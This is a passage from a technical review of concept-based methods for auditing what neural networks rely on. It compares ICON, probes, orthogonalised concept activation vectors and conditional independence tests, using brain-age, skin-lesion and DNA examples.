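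The other network estimated a person's age, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's output to age and less than 1% to the other concepts it selected, leaving 22% unexplained. The probe also ranked many other concepts highly, with employment status at the top. Retired people tend to be old, so a good estimate of age also predicts employment status fairly well.

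Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight in total, and ran two checks. First, they selected people so that the concept no longer correlated with age, and measured whether the network's error grew compared with a matched group. Second, they tested whether the output still tracked the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. They repeated this for five networks and used the highest p-value.

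| Concept | ICON score | Probe score | Change in error (years) | Highest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | not feasible | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
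| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | not feasible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant, so the first check supported neither the concepts that only the probe had flagged nor ICON's concepts. The check also couldn't be applied to employment status, the probe's top concept, because the youngest groups contained no retired people.

The second check, with a threshold of 0.00625, picked out the same three concepts that ICON ranked highest. The match is a little lucky, because blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold and ICON's scores for its second to fifth concepts all round to 0.001. The table does support the conclusion that a probe score of 0.36 can come entirely from a correlation with age.

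The team that designed ICON ran all these experiments, and we know of no outside group that has repeated them. The code is public, and the ToyBrains part needs no medical data, so a replication with better CAV baselines would be fairly easy.

### Forcing concept directions apart

Another response to correlated concepts is to keep CAVs but fit them together. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from mean-difference directions and add a penalty when two of them aren't perpendicular. If the rows of $V$ are the directions and $I$ is the identity matrix, they minimise

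$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert V V^\top - I \rVert^2$$

The first term keeps each direction close to its concept, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular, and detection got only slightly worse on average. Detection improved for some attributes and worsened for others, most of all for "young". A very large $\alpha$ ruined detection because the penalty then outweighs the first term.

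The perpendicular directions were better for editing. When Erogullari and colleagues moved an image generator's internal state along the ordinary "necktie" direction, moustaches and glasses also appeared on the faces. The perpendicular direction added the necktie with less of these other features. In another test, they added a timestamp to 40% of the blond training images, often along with a white box. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the network's activations considerably lowered accuracy on clean images. When they removed the perpendicular direction instead, the network remained accurate on both clean and timestamped images.

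They didn't test whether perpendicular directions measure importance better, and there is reason to doubt that they always do. Perpendicular directions are right if the network represents the concepts separately and the concepts are correlated only in the data. Suppose one unit responds to rulers and another to lighting, and the two concepts correlate at 0.5. The mean differences are then proportional to $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. Rotating them away from each other by equal amounts until they are perpendicular gives the correct directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

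The same adjustment creates an error if the network's own directions overlap. In the earlier two-unit example with $a_1 = c + d$ and $a_2 = d$, the ruler direction is $(1, 0)$ and the lighting direction is $(1, 1)$. When rulers and lighting are independent, the mean differences recover both directions. Rotating the two by equal angles in opposite directions to make them perpendicular changes the ruler direction to about $(0.92, -0.38)$. An output equal to $a_2$ does not depend on rulers, but its measured sensitivity to rulers changes from 0 to about −0.38.

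A detection check would not catch this, because the altered direction perfectly separates photographs with rulers from those without, while the correct direction has an AUROC of 0.875. Erogullari and colleagues found that detection often improved at first as the directions moved apart, and attributed this to fitting the concepts jointly. The example suggests that the improvement may instead occur because the penalty turns a mean difference into something more like a classifier direction.

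Regressing the activations on all the labels jointly gives the right directions in both examples. Rane and colleagues included such a regression among their baselines but used only the size of its coefficients. Projecting the gradient onto those coefficients would give a CAV score that accounts for correlated concepts and still measures how the output responds. The score would be unstable when concepts nearly coincide.

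### Testing for conditional independence

The second check on the brain-age network was a *conditional independence test*, which can also serve as an audit by itself. It asks whether the network's prediction $\hat{Y}$ still carries information about concept $j$ once we know all the other concepts. If $Z_j$ is the concept and $Z_{-j}$ the rest, the hypothesis to reject is

$$\hat{Y} \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$$

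*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) defines a concept's importance to a fixed model in this way and gives a version for a single input. It stresses that the test should use the model's prediction rather than the true label, because the model may have learned associations that don't hold for the label.

Rane and colleagues used a test called the generalised covariance measure. An analyst predicts $\hat{Y}$ and $Z_j$ separately from the other concepts, then multiplies the two residuals. If the average product differs clearly from zero, the analyst rejects the hypothesis. In the income example, removing the effect of sex from $h$ leaves only noise unrelated to income, so the test correctly doesn't flag income. Removing the effect of income from $h$ and from sex leaves a covariance of 0.6, so the test correctly flags sex. The two predictions can use any regression method, so the test doesn't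 assume that the relationships are linear. However, the predictions must be accurate, and the test can miss a dependence that leaves the residuals uncorrelated.

Like ICON, the test can go wrong when a relevant concept is missing or badly labelled. Suppose $x$ is a lesion's true irregularity and a network's score is $0.8x + 0.6 \cdot \text{noise}$, so rulers don't affect it. An expert's rating of irregularity has a correlation of 0.5 with $x$. Rulers have a correlation of 0.6 with $x$, because doctors measure suspicious lesions, and are related to the rating only through $x$. The rating only partly accounts for $x$, so the score is still correlated with rulers after we control for the rating, and with enough photographs the test will flag rulers. ICON would attribute 23% of the variance in the score to rulers and 7% to the rating. Clinical features are often harder to label than rulers, so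 this could easily happen in a real audit.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which shares some authors with ICON, applies conditional tests to a network's units and compares activations with relevance. Its simulation has 32 units, each detecting one short pattern in a DNA sequence. The researchers controlled which patterns affected the true outcome and which units the network used. The table shows which units the tests detected when there was enough data.

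| Pattern affects the outcome | Network uses the unit | Detected from activations | Detected from relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | no |

Here relevance adds information to activations because it separates the informative units that the network uses from those it doesn't. But the third row contains the shortcuts, which are units that the network uses even though their patterns have no effect on the outcome. The tests exclude these units by design because they compare each unit with the true outcome, and the paper counts it as an error when a simple ranking by relevance selects them. An auditor looking for rulers would want to find these units, and so should test against the network's prediction instead.

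Conditional tests can also miss concepts that nearly duplicate each other. If an auditor labels both "ruler" and "scale markings", and the two almost always appear together, each adds almost nothing once the other is known, so the test may detect neither even if the network relies on them heavily. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* tests groups of correlated units first and splits a group only if it detects an effect for the whole group. When the patterns of two units had a correlation of 0.9, this located almost every pair at all sample sizes from 200 up, whereas testing units one by one needed at least 2,000. An auditor could group concept labels in the same way, but would then learn only that the network uses rulers or scale markings, not which.
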